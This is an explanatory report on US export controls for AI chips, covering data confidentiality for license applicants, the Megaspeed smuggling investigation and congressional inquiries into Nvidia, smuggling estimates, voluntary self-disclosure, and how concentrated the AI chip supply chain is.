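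In 2023, hackers whom American officials linked to China broke into the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who was in charge of chip controls. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so they didn't need her password. A federal review board later counted 22 affected organizations and more than 500 people. Raimondo's messages could have been useful to Beijing even if they mentioned no company's license application. But companies file those applications in a separate system, SNAP-R, and there is no public evidence that the hackers got into it.

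In 2006, hackers working through Chinese servers broke into BIS's computers. BIS had to replace hundreds of machines and cut off internet access for much of its staff. Commerce said it had found no sign of stolen data, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft could have gone unnoticed.

American companies have faced similar demands from China. In April 2025, Beijing began requiring licenses to export seven rare earth elements and magnets containing them, which carmakers and many other manufacturers need. In June, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese commerce ministry was asking applicants for production details and confidential customer lists. Some companies also had to provide product drawings or photographs of their factories. China's export control law requires officials to protect trade secrets, but a foreign company is unlikely to find out whether they do.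 As with the 2021 request, the complaints were about what the government might do with the data, and no public case has shown that an official passed an applicant's file to a Chinese competitor.

The US and Chinese governments now each collect customer lists from the other country's companies as a condition of trade. A company that buys Chinese magnets and American chips may have to explain parts of its business to both governments.

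### Ways to reveal less

The easiest protection is to mark each confidential page and explain why its release would cause harm. ECRA restricts what committees may disclose only if a company submitted the information "on a confidential basis," so a company should state explicitly that it is doing so. When someone requests records, a 1987 executive order also generally requires agencies to notify a company before releasing information it has marked. Marking everything is less effective, because officials may stop taking the marks seriously, and a company can't easily claim secrecy for a figure it has already given investors. Even a proper mark would not have stopped the full House committee from deciding to publish.

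A customer can also send sensitive details straight to BIS. Operators that seek approval as validated end users already do this, so Nvidia doesn't need to see their guard schedules or network plans. The same approach would let a cloud company keep its tenant list from its chip supplier, which might otherwise use the list to find new customers. But under the January 2026 policy the seller has to certify facts about the buyer, and few sellers would want to vouch for a list they had never seen. BIS would need to accept the buyer's certification instead. It would also have to match more documents from more companies, and Chinese law may prevent a buyer from sending some data to a foreign enforcement agency.

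Companies can answer some questions with a range. To allow exports of 579,868 H200s, BIS needs to know that American shipments have reached 1,159,736. The seller can answer "at least 1.2 million" and keep the exact total private, but "between 1 million and 1.5 million" is too wide because the total could be below the required number. Ranges therefore work best for companies that pass easily. They also make BIS's checks harder, because it can compare them with customs records less precisely.

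An independent auditor can examine the exact figures and tell BIS only whether they meet the requirement. The January policy already uses a laboratory in this way to test chips, and an accounting firm could do the same for sales records. This costs money and gives one more organization access to the secrets. An auditor that the seller chooses and pays would have the same conflict of interest as the laboratories.

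Cryptography can answer the same question without showing the figures to an auditor. The seller starts by making a "commitment" to each number, a kind of sealed envelope that it can't alter later. A common method uses two public numbers, *g* and *h*, and a random secret, *r*:

commitment to *x* = *gˣ* × *hʳ*

The random part hides *x*, and the arithmetic takes place in a system where nobody can feasibly work backward. Let S be the seller's American shipments and E its exports to China, with secrets *r* and *s*. BIS can divide the first commitment by the square of the second:

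(*g*^S × *h*^*r*) ÷ (*g*^E × *h*^*s*)² = *g*^(S − 2E) × *h*^(*r* − 2*s*)

BIS has now computed a commitment to S − 2E without learning S or E. The seller then supplies a "range proof" that this hidden number is zero or more, which means the seller meets the 50% cap. With 1.3 million American shipments and 579,868 exports, the hidden number would be 140,264, but BIS would learn only that it isn't negative.

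The mathematics is ready for use. The cryptocurrency Monero has used compact range proofs since 2018 to hide the amounts people pay each other, and an ordinary computer can check one in a fraction of a second. However, a seller can make a valid proof about a false sales total. American customers could reduce this risk by signing for the chips they receive, but this would take a lot of organizing. No export control agency has announced that it accepts such proofs.

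A related method, private set intersection, lets two parties find the names that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. A cloud company and BIS could use it to compare tenants with an unpublished watchlist. The company can check the published blacklists itself. Technology companies already use versions of this method to warn people about stolen passwords, among other things. Companies are harder to match than passwords, which match exactly, because a company's name can have several English spellings and a company can operate through a new subsidiary.

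Hardware could provide evidence of how a data center uses its chips. Nvidia's H100 and later data center chips can already sign a statement about their identity and firmware state, a process called attestation, and can keep a customer's data encrypted while it moves to and from the chip. Operators could extend this to count how many chips a tenant is using without revealing its data or model. Proving that a tenant is running a recommender system, or that it isn't training a language model, is still a research problem. The signing keys are also a weak point. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server, such as the data center's operator, could use less than $1,000 of equipment to extract keys from the secure areas of recent Intel and AMD processors, and then undermine the attestation of Nvidia chips attached to them.

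## When the regulator depends on the seller for evidence

Once an AI chip has left the United States, BIS usually has to ask the seller where it went. Nvidia knows the serial numbers of its accelerators and which company bought them. Most go to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, whose records link each chip to a server and each server to a customer. A data center's later repair request can show that a chip is not at the location listed in the sales records. Nvidia's staff also visit large customers and can see whether the servers are there.

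BIS has far fewer ways to find out for itself. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million, to cover all kinds of goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. It has several hundred employees and posts about a dozen export control officers abroad. In 2025, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the early 2020s, BIS made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, in which officials visit a buyer to confirm the goods are where they should be. The host government has to allow the visit, and the officer needs the seller's serial numbers to know which machines to look for.

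The seller's records have gaps too. In July 2025, Reuters found about a dozen small companies in China repairing banned Nvidia chips, including one that repaired up to 500 a month. Nvidia argues that smuggled chips are a bad bargain because it supports only authorized products. But these companies' customers have no need to contact Nvidia, so they do not appear in its support records.

### The Megaspeed case

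Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, has been one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, about 20 times BIS's annual budget. US investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it or Nvidia.

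The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, the Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with Commerce. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told Congress that US authorities asked the company for records on Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025, BIS asked Nvidia for a broad set of records on direct and indirect sales. That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said publicly that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion.

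BIS agents inspected Megaspeed on June 24, 2025, and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. Singapore's police had been investigating the company since February. The police learned of the American interest only on the day of the inspection, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

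In August 2025, Teter emailed the BIS agents and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The New York Times reported this from unnamed sources, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agents declined to meet Teter and passed his emails on to Kessler. Kessler told them to follow the rules strictly, according to a Commerce official who spoke to the Times. Some officials still worried that the contact had broken procedure and might compromise the case. Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

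The Commerce and Justice departments give a different account. In a joint statement, they said Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June inspection, and they did not mention the emails. They also criticized "inaccurate information" in the press without identifying it. A Commerce spokesperson said the department had acted "strictly by the book," according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. The two accounts are compatible, because a transfer later in 2025 would have followed both the inspection and the emails. Nobody has shown that the emails caused the transfer or weakened the case.

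The date Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed is also disputed. The departments said that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. But *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that Teter could not recall a block in June and testified under oath that he ordered one in October. He said he ordered it because an Nvidia team had been unable to finish a physical check at a site in Malaysia, where the authorities were doing their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place. If Teter is right, Nvidia could have kept selling to Megaspeed for about four months after US agents inspected the company. Nvidia's order records would probably settle the question.

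In October 2025, Nvidia said publicly that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of diversion. That could have been true of the sites it saw. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reported that US personnel had found some of Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in boxes at a Malaysian technology park. Those servers had not reached China, but boxed servers are easy to move, so a visit is weak evidence of where they will be a month later.

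Singapore's police had trouble getting evidence from a different seller, Supermicro. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had gone on from there. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, Supermicro gave only limited cooperation, and repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI for help with the company produced little. In February 2026, the police concluded that they didn't have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the suspected false declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

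BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, on November 23, 2026, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They now need a license for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion without finding that any had occurred. Megaspeed says it is cooperating with US authorities, and it has hired an American law firm to count all its chips. A full count matched against Nvidia's serial numbers would be strong evidence for or against diversion, but it would not show who was using the chips remotely.

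### The inquiries into Nvidia

Congress is investigating how Nvidia and Commerce behaved. In November 2026, Democrats began examining whether Nvidia's contacts with officials had influenced the case, according to Outlook India (2026). Two Republican-led House committees interviewed Jensen Huang on December 1 and Teter on December 2. Teter said he told Huang about the October block "right away," while Huang said he learned of it "quite a bit later," according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Based on their reading of the testimony, the chairmen questioned whether Nvidia had "basic export control compliance systems," according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). Neither committee has made a formal finding.

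Jensen Huang's position on smuggling has changed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says in *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) that he stopped repeating his earlier denials in the interview and admitted there was evidence of smuggling. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026).

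Part of the inquiry concerns Nvidia's motives. The Times reported that US officials believe Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, and Jensen Huang has admitted to a relationship with her. China has called the spying claims smears, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage. Committee members asked Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to her. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility," according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). His answer shows that he has doubts, but it does not establish that the favor took place.

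Nvidia's board has opened its own investigation. California's attorney general is separately investigating the company's China sales but has not publicly accused it of breaking the law.

### How many chips have got through

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling to China comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote for CNAS in June 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide mainly because they worked from reported cases and had to judge how much smuggling goes unreported.

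A month later, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It also found Chinese sellers asking about $489,000 for a server with eight B200s. If all the chips were B200s at that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,400 of them, or roughly 65,000 a year at the same rate. This figure is a minimum and covers a different period from the CNAS estimate, but it is well within the CNAS range.

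The largest American prosecution makes the bottom of that range look low, at least for 2025. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, along with a sales manager and a contractor, alleging that they sent servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (2026) puts the alleged diversion at more than $2.5 billion, and Bot Mutiny reports that $510 million of it allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including a share of the server's price, that is about 10,000 chips. One group would have moved as many chips in a few weeks as CNAS's lowest estimate for all of 2024. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

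Prosecutors also allege that the group showed inspectors dummy servers with serial-number labels taken from real ones. If so, an inspector who checked only the labels would have found nothing wrong. A test that ran each machine, or required each chip to sign a random number, would be much harder to fake.

Other cases are smaller but further along. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that they exported or tried to export. The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Singapore prosecutors have charged four people and four companies with fraud over server purchases, and in July 2026 they added charges including money laundering, according to the Singapore Police Force (2026). Singapore does not enforce American export controls,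 so its cases depend on whether the defendants lied to their suppliers.

A guilty plea or conviction is the best evidence that a particular shipment was illegal. It gives little idea of the total amount of smuggling, because investigators catch an unknown share of smugglers and cases can reach court years after the crime. A rise in prosecutions might mean more smuggling or better policing.

Chinese purchasing records show the buyer's side of the trade. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports on such records for universities that the US government has restricted. In an earlier search of public tenders, Reuters found that two universities had bought A100s when they were already under US restrictions. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought six in May 2023, and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China bought one in December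 2022.

These records are valuable because neither Nvidia nor BIS produces them. A contract award can name the buyer, the chip, the price and the local supplier. But it usually doesn't show how the chip entered China, and a supplier might have imported an A100 legally before the controls began in October 2022. Some tenders never lead to a delivery. The quantities in public tenders are often tiny compared with the CNAS estimate, partly because private companies don't have to publish what they buy. Buyers may also leave out the name of the chip now that they know foreigners read the tenders.

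### Reporting one's own violation

BIS also depends on companies to report themselves. Under section 764.5 of the EAR, a company that thinks it has broken the rules can make a voluntary self-disclosure. For a significant violation, it sends a first notice and then usually has 180 days to submit a full account of how the violation happened, including the names and addresses of everyone involved, the items, and their value. BIS also recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports. That review may uncover violations nobody suspected, which the company would then have to explain.

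In return, BIS's guidelines roughly halve the starting point for the company's fine. They also count it against a company if it deliberately chooses not to disclose a significant violation. To get the reduction, the company has to disclose before the government learns substantially the same facts elsewhere and begins investigating. If Nvidia found a violation in its Megaspeed sales now, it would probably be too late to get the reduction, because Commerce has been investigating those sales since 2024.

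The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries shows what the discount can be worth. It disclosed that it had made 74 shipments of wafers, worth $17.1 million, to SJ Semiconductor, a blacklisted Chinese packaging company. It blamed a data-entry error that had kept its screening system from catching the sales. In November 2024, BIS fined it $500,000. The maximum for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of a little over $360,000, whichever is larger, so GlobalFoundries faced at least $34.2 million. A company that compared only these two sums would come out ahead by disclosing if it thought the chance of getting caught was above about 1.5%:

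$500,000 ÷ $34,200,000 ≈ 0.015

BIS rarely imposes the maximum penalty, so the true break-even point is usually higher. But it did impose the maximum in February 2026, when Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the chipmaking equipment it had sent through South Korea to SMIC, China's largest foundry. The government had been investigating Applied for years. Besides the difference in disclosure, Applied's shipments were worth about seven times as much as those in the other case and did not result from a data-entry error.

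A seller deciding whether to report a customer has to consider more than fines. It may lose the customer, and BIS can use the report to look into the seller's other deals. The Justice Department can also still bring criminal charges after a disclosure to BIS. Self-disclosure therefore works best for honest mistakes at companies with lawyers and compliance staff. A front company set up to smuggle chips gains nothing by disclosing, so BIS will hear about it only from the sellers it deceived or from somebody outside the sale.

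### Does one large seller help or hinder the regulator?

A dominant seller has advantages for BIS. A single records request to Nvidia covers most of the market, and Nvidia can afford to visit sites and trace serial numbers. If Nvidia puts a customer on its no-sell list, the customer can't easily find comparable chips elsewhere. With ten sellers of equal size, a smuggler could buy a little from each, and BIS would have to combine ten sets of records to notice the pattern.

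But officials can also come to depend on the same company. According to Evans, Teter testified that a senior Commerce official asked him to help work out terms for Chinese companies to buy H200s. He sent a draft to prospective buyers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, and passed their changes on to the government. One member of Congress asked him about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some customer checks only to purchases of $1 billion or more. He could not recall the final threshold, but said detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms. Teter also said he knew of no checks by Nvidia in China on where the H200s had ended up.

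The concern is that Nvidia helped decide how much its own customers would have to reveal. Regulators do often consult the companies they regulate, and terms that no buyer would accept would have had the same effect as a ban. But Kessler oversees both the staff who license Nvidia's sales and the agents who investigate its customers, so Nvidia could raise an enforcement case with the official whose approval it needed for exports. The government also had money at stake. Teter said the administration had expected 15% of Nvidia's H20 sales to China in 2025, though Nvidia paid nothing.

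Some of the evidence points the other way. The agents refused to meet Teter, the criminal investigation went ahead, and BIS eventually blacklisted Megaspeed. The blacklisting came 17 months after the inspection, and President Trump said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "might have delayed it," according to Public Trust Tracker. But *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. Much of the delay may therefore have had nothing to do with Nvidia.

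The public evidence clearly shows that Nvidia had access to the officials who regulate it and helped shape the H200 terms, but it does not establish that Nvidia changed the course of the Megaspeed investigation. Having more sellers would not remove regulators' dependence on them for evidence, since Singapore's police could not get what they wanted from Supermicro, a much smaller company.

BIS could instead collect the evidence at the time of sale. It now often asks for records after it becomes suspicious, so the seller learns which customer is under investigation. Nvidia knew of the interest in Megaspeed by late 2024, months before agents inspected the company. If chipmakers and server makers each had to report serial numbers and buyers for every sale, BIS could compare the two sets of records without alerting anyone. It would need more analysts, and the database would be an attractive target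 for hackers.

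## Measuring dependence on one chip supplier

In 2026 Nvidia has from about half to about 90% of the AI chip market, depending on what an analyst counts. The highest estimates include only companies that sell accelerators to others. The lowest estimates count every high-end chip equally, including those that Google and Amazon have made for their own data centers.

### Revenue

Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, some of it from networking equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip sales, computing products have made up 80% to 85% of the division's revenue in recent years. At 80%, computing products would have brought in about $86 billion that quarter.

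AMD had $8.5 billion in data center revenue in its third quarter, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). That includes AMD's ordinary server processors, but even if it were all from accelerators, Nvidia would have 91% of the two companies' total. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese news article, also gives Nvidia about 90%, but doesn't explain the calculation.

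This comparison leaves out Google's TPUs, because Google uses most of them itself. The closest equivalent to sales revenue is what Google pays Broadcom, which does the TPU's physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. VoxBooster's *AI Chips Statistics 2026* (2026), an unsigned compilation, lists a Broadcom forecast of $10.7 billion in AI revenue for the quarter to early May. Adding that to the total lowers Nvidia's share to about 82%. This figure is rough, because the quarters don't match and Broadcom has other AI customers.

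Revenue also overstates Nvidia's share of production because its prices are high. Huxiu puts the price of a top Nvidia chip at about $30,000 and the company's profit margin at 75%, about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. At those margins, a chip that costs $7,500 to make would sell for $30,000 from Nvidia and about $16,700 from the competitor, so Nvidia would receive 1.8 times as much revenue for an identical chip.

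### Units

DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) counts chips, including those that cloud companies build for themselves. It forecasts 2027 shipments and gives growth rates, from which the 2026 figures follow:

| | 2026 units (millions) | 2026 share | 2027 units (millions) | 2027 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 7.70 | 48.8% | 9.10 | 35.1% |
| Google | 3.42 | 21.7% | 8.01 | 30.9% |
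| Other custom chips, such as Amazon's | 3.81 | 24.2% | 7.25 | 27.9% |
| Other GPUs, mainly AMD's | 0.84 | 5.3% | 1.59 | 6.1% |

Nvidia's share falls even though it ships 18% more chips, because Google more than doubles its output. TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese research firm, expects a slower change. It forecasts that 27.8% of the AI servers shipped in 2026 will contain custom chips, while the DIGITIMES figures imply that custom chips make up 46% of high-end accelerators. Part of the gap arises because TrendForce counts servers and DIGITIMES counts chips. In March, TrendForce forecast that nearly 40% of AI servers would use custom chips by 2030.

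Chip counts depend on what is counted as one chip. In late 2025, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI explains that he was counting dies, and each Blackwell package has two, so customers had received 3 million of what most people would call a chip. Using a model based on revenue and prices, Epoch AI estimates about 2.5 million. Epoch AI has its best data on Nvidia, so its estimates for other companies are probably further off.

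### Computing power

A count of units treats a slow chip and a fast one as equal. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* corrects for this by converting every chip into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak dense 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak dense 8-bit speed)

Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon said in early 2026 that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Each is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so together they count as roughly 920,000. Nvidia's 3 million Blackwells count as about 6.8 million if all were B200s. On that assumption, Amazon had nearly half as many Trainium2s as Nvidia had Blackwells, but they provided only 14% as much computing power.

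Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The 3 million Blackwells and 4 million older Hopper chips that Huang reported for Nvidia equal about 10.8 million H100-equivalents, or 54% of the total. This share is a minimum because it excludes Nvidia's sales to China, its older A100s and everything it shipped after October. Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's share around that time at more than 60%.

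Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and use, which leaves about 16 million H100-equivalents of this hardware in operation. It does not model smuggled chips when it assigns hardware to owners, but even several hundred thousand of them would barely change the worldwide shares.

Nobody publishes a full count of computing power on order. Nvidia's supply commitments (promises to buy parts and manufacturing) rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At Nvidia's current cost of sales, $390 billion would cover more than three years. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. These sums suggest that Nvidia expects to keep growing, but they can't be compared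 directly with Google's or Amazon's plans.

The 2027 unit forecast can partly substitute for data on computing power. If we assume that the average Nvidia chip that year is twice as fast as the average rival chip, Nvidia's 35.1% share of units becomes 52% of computing power.

### The concentration index

Competition authorities often summarize a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the market shares, in percent. For four companies with shares of 70, 15, 10 and 5, it is:

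70² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 4,900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 5,250

Squaring the shares gives large companies most of the weight. In this example, the leader accounts for 93% of the index. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same result, here about 1.9.

The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, a threshold set in their 2023 merger guidelines. The Trump administration kept those guidelines, as The Global Legal Post notes. The agencies use this threshold to decide which mergers to examine more closely. A high score does not mean that a company has broken the law.

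Analysts rarely know every company's share of the AI chip market, but they can still set limits. If only the leader's share is known, the index is lowest when many tiny companies split the rest and highest when a single company has all of it:

| Measure | Nvidia's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator market, August 2026 (Huxiu) | About 90% | 8,100 to 8,200 |
| AI chip market, 2025 (TrendForce) | About 70% | 4,900 to 5,800 |
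| Computing power sold by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | More than 60% | At least 3,600 |
| High-end units, 2026 (DIGITIMES) | 48.8% | 2,850 to 3,460 |
| High-end units, 2027 forecast (DIGITIMES) | 35.1% | 2,190 to 3,010 |

The second row uses an October 2025 estimate by TrendForce (2025). The last two rows have narrower limits because DIGITIMES also gives Google's share and separates custom chips from GPUs.

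The market is highly concentrated by all of these measures. The 2027 figures describe a market with two large suppliers, but many buyers will not be able to choose between them. Google keeps many of its TPUs and rents out others through its cloud, so a university that wants to own its hardware can't count Google's whole share as an alternative. The 90% figure is a better guide for that buyer.

Worldwide shares also combine markets that politics has largely separated. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from AI computing chips in China, and analysts expect Chinese designers to supply 90% of their home market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei can therefore have a small worldwide share while being a major supplier in China.

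Dependence varies just as much between companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, most of it in TPUs, while the other large American cloud companies relied mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so the cloud companies they rent from partly determine how much they depend on Nvidia. Nvidia also depends on the largest cloud companies, which supplied $60.1 billion, or 56%, of its data center revenue last quarter.

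### Concentration below the chip designers

A developer can apply the index to its own purchases. Suppose it gets 50% of its computing power from Nvidia chips, 30% from Google's and 20% from Amazon's. Its index for chip designers is 3,800, much better than the 10,000 of a company that uses only Nvidia. But TSMC makes all three designs, so its index for foundries is still 10,000. An earthquake or a blockade that stopped TSMC's factories would cut off all three suppliers at once.

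Other layers of the supply chain have their own leaders:

| Layer | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | HHI of 2,850 to 3,460 by units in 2026 |
| Programming software | Nvidia's CUDA, AMD's ROCm, Google's XLA, Amazon's Neuron, Huawei's CANN | High, with no agreed measure |
| Networking | Nvidia, Broadcom, Arista and others | Lower between racks than inside them |
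| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | HHI of about 4,170 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with ASE, Amkor and Intel well behind | Very high |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | HHI of at least 8,100 if TSMC has 90% |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | HHI of 10,000 |

The memory figure uses Counterpoint Research's revenue shares for the third quarter of 2025, which were 57% for SK Hynix, 22% for Samsung and 21% for Micron. These shares change quickly when one company's new memory passes a big customer's tests. The market share of ASML, a Dutch company, changes much less. ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy from it.

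AI chip makers also depend on little-known materials. DIGITIMES lists T-glass and ABF substrates among the bottlenecks for 2027. T-glass is a fine glass cloth that keeps large chip packages from warping, and one Japanese company, Nittobo, makes most of it. ABF substrates connect a chip to its circuit board, and another Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes nearly all of the insulating film they are named after. A shortage of either T-glass or the film would affect both Nvidia and its rivals.

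The chips that researchers name in their papers are one imperfect sign of concentration in software. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that Nvidia remains dominant. Citations of AMD's chips rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, and those of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213. Citations of TPUs fell by 7%, even though Google was making many more of them, which shows the limits of this measure. The companies that use most of the world's chips publish little about their work, so citations probably reflect what students and academics learn to program more than what large data centers run.

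### What keeps buyers with Nvidia

CUDA is the software that programmers have used since 2007 to run general calculations on Nvidia's GPUs. A program that runs on the chip is called a kernel. AI developers usually write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls libraries of ready-made kernels for common steps like multiplying matrices. Nvidia's engineers have spent many years tuning these libraries for each generation of chips.

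Code that uses only PyTorch's standard functions can move to another supplier's chips fairly easily. AMD's version of PyTorch accepts the device name "cuda," so some programs run unchanged. Custom kernels are harder to move because programmers write them to suit the details of one chip. For example, Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's data center GPUs in groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 may give wrong answers or leave half the chip idle. Google's TPUs differ more from Nvidia's GPUs. Google's XLA compiler works best when the size of every array is fixed in advance, so code that changes those sizes as it runs may need a new design.

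AMD offers a tool that translates CUDA source code into AMD's own language. Nvidia's license forbids users to reverse engineer the compiled output of its tools in order to run it on other companies' chips. This restriction doesn't prevent source code translation, but it makes it riskier to run old programs on those chips when nobody has the source code.

The way chips are linked also makes it harder to switch suppliers. Nvidia's largest current systems connect 72 GPUs in one rack so closely that a program can treat them almost as a single machine, while Google connects up to 9,216 seventh-generation TPUs in a grid. A team that has divided a model among 72 GPUs has to divide it again for the grid and find new ways to hide communication delays. A rival with a faster chip may still lose the sale because of the rest of its system. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to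 $115.8 billion*, observes that cloud operators now choose among complete systems, so networking, cooling and software count alongside chip speed.

Staff also need time to learn how a new chip fails. An experienced team knows which error messages matter and which settings to try first, but much of that knowledge is useless on another company's hardware.

Factory capacity also limits customers' ability to switch suppliers. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Nvidia would use about 60% of the world's 2026 supply of CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips. Even a customer that has rewritten all its software for AMD can buy only as many chips as AMD can get packaged.

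Nvidia may soon have more influence over software. In November 2026 it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open AI models and maintains widely used code for running them, including on rival chips. Nvidia could keep supporting rival chips and still have new features work on its own chips first.

### How well code moves to other chips

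The clearest early measurement is *The Grand Illusion* (2023), in which Fraser Mince, Dzung Dinh and colleagues ran functions from popular AI frameworks on different types of hardware. They found that a framework could lose more than 40% of its key functions when moved from one type to another, and that some functions that still worked ran far slower.

A December 2024 test by the research firm SemiAnalysis shows how much poor software can slow a chip. AMD's MI300X is rated at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 32% more than the 989 trillion of Nvidia's H100. In matrix multiplication, however, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion, 14% less than the H100's roughly 720 trillion. This is also a reason to be careful with H100-equivalents, which use rated speeds.

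Both results are old for this field, and AMD has improved its software since. By October 2025, SemiAnalysis had found newer AMD chips competitive with Nvidia's on cost for running some models. Large developers have also shown that using a second or third type of chip is practical. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

However, supporting several chips takes ongoing work. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that a bug in the TPU compiler had sometimes made Claude choose the wrong words. The bug did not affect the other chips, and Anthropic's usual tests missed it. A company with three kinds of hardware has to check after every major change that its model behaves the same way on all of them.

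AI coding agents have almost certainly reduced the work of porting software between chips, though there are few public measurements of how much. The work suits them because they can check the new version's output against the original program's and time how fast it runs. In January 2026, one developer reported using Claude Code to move a CUDA program to AMD's software in about 30 minutes, but this is an anecdote about a single program. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent made an important TPU kernel 23% faster, even though experts had already tuned it, and this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

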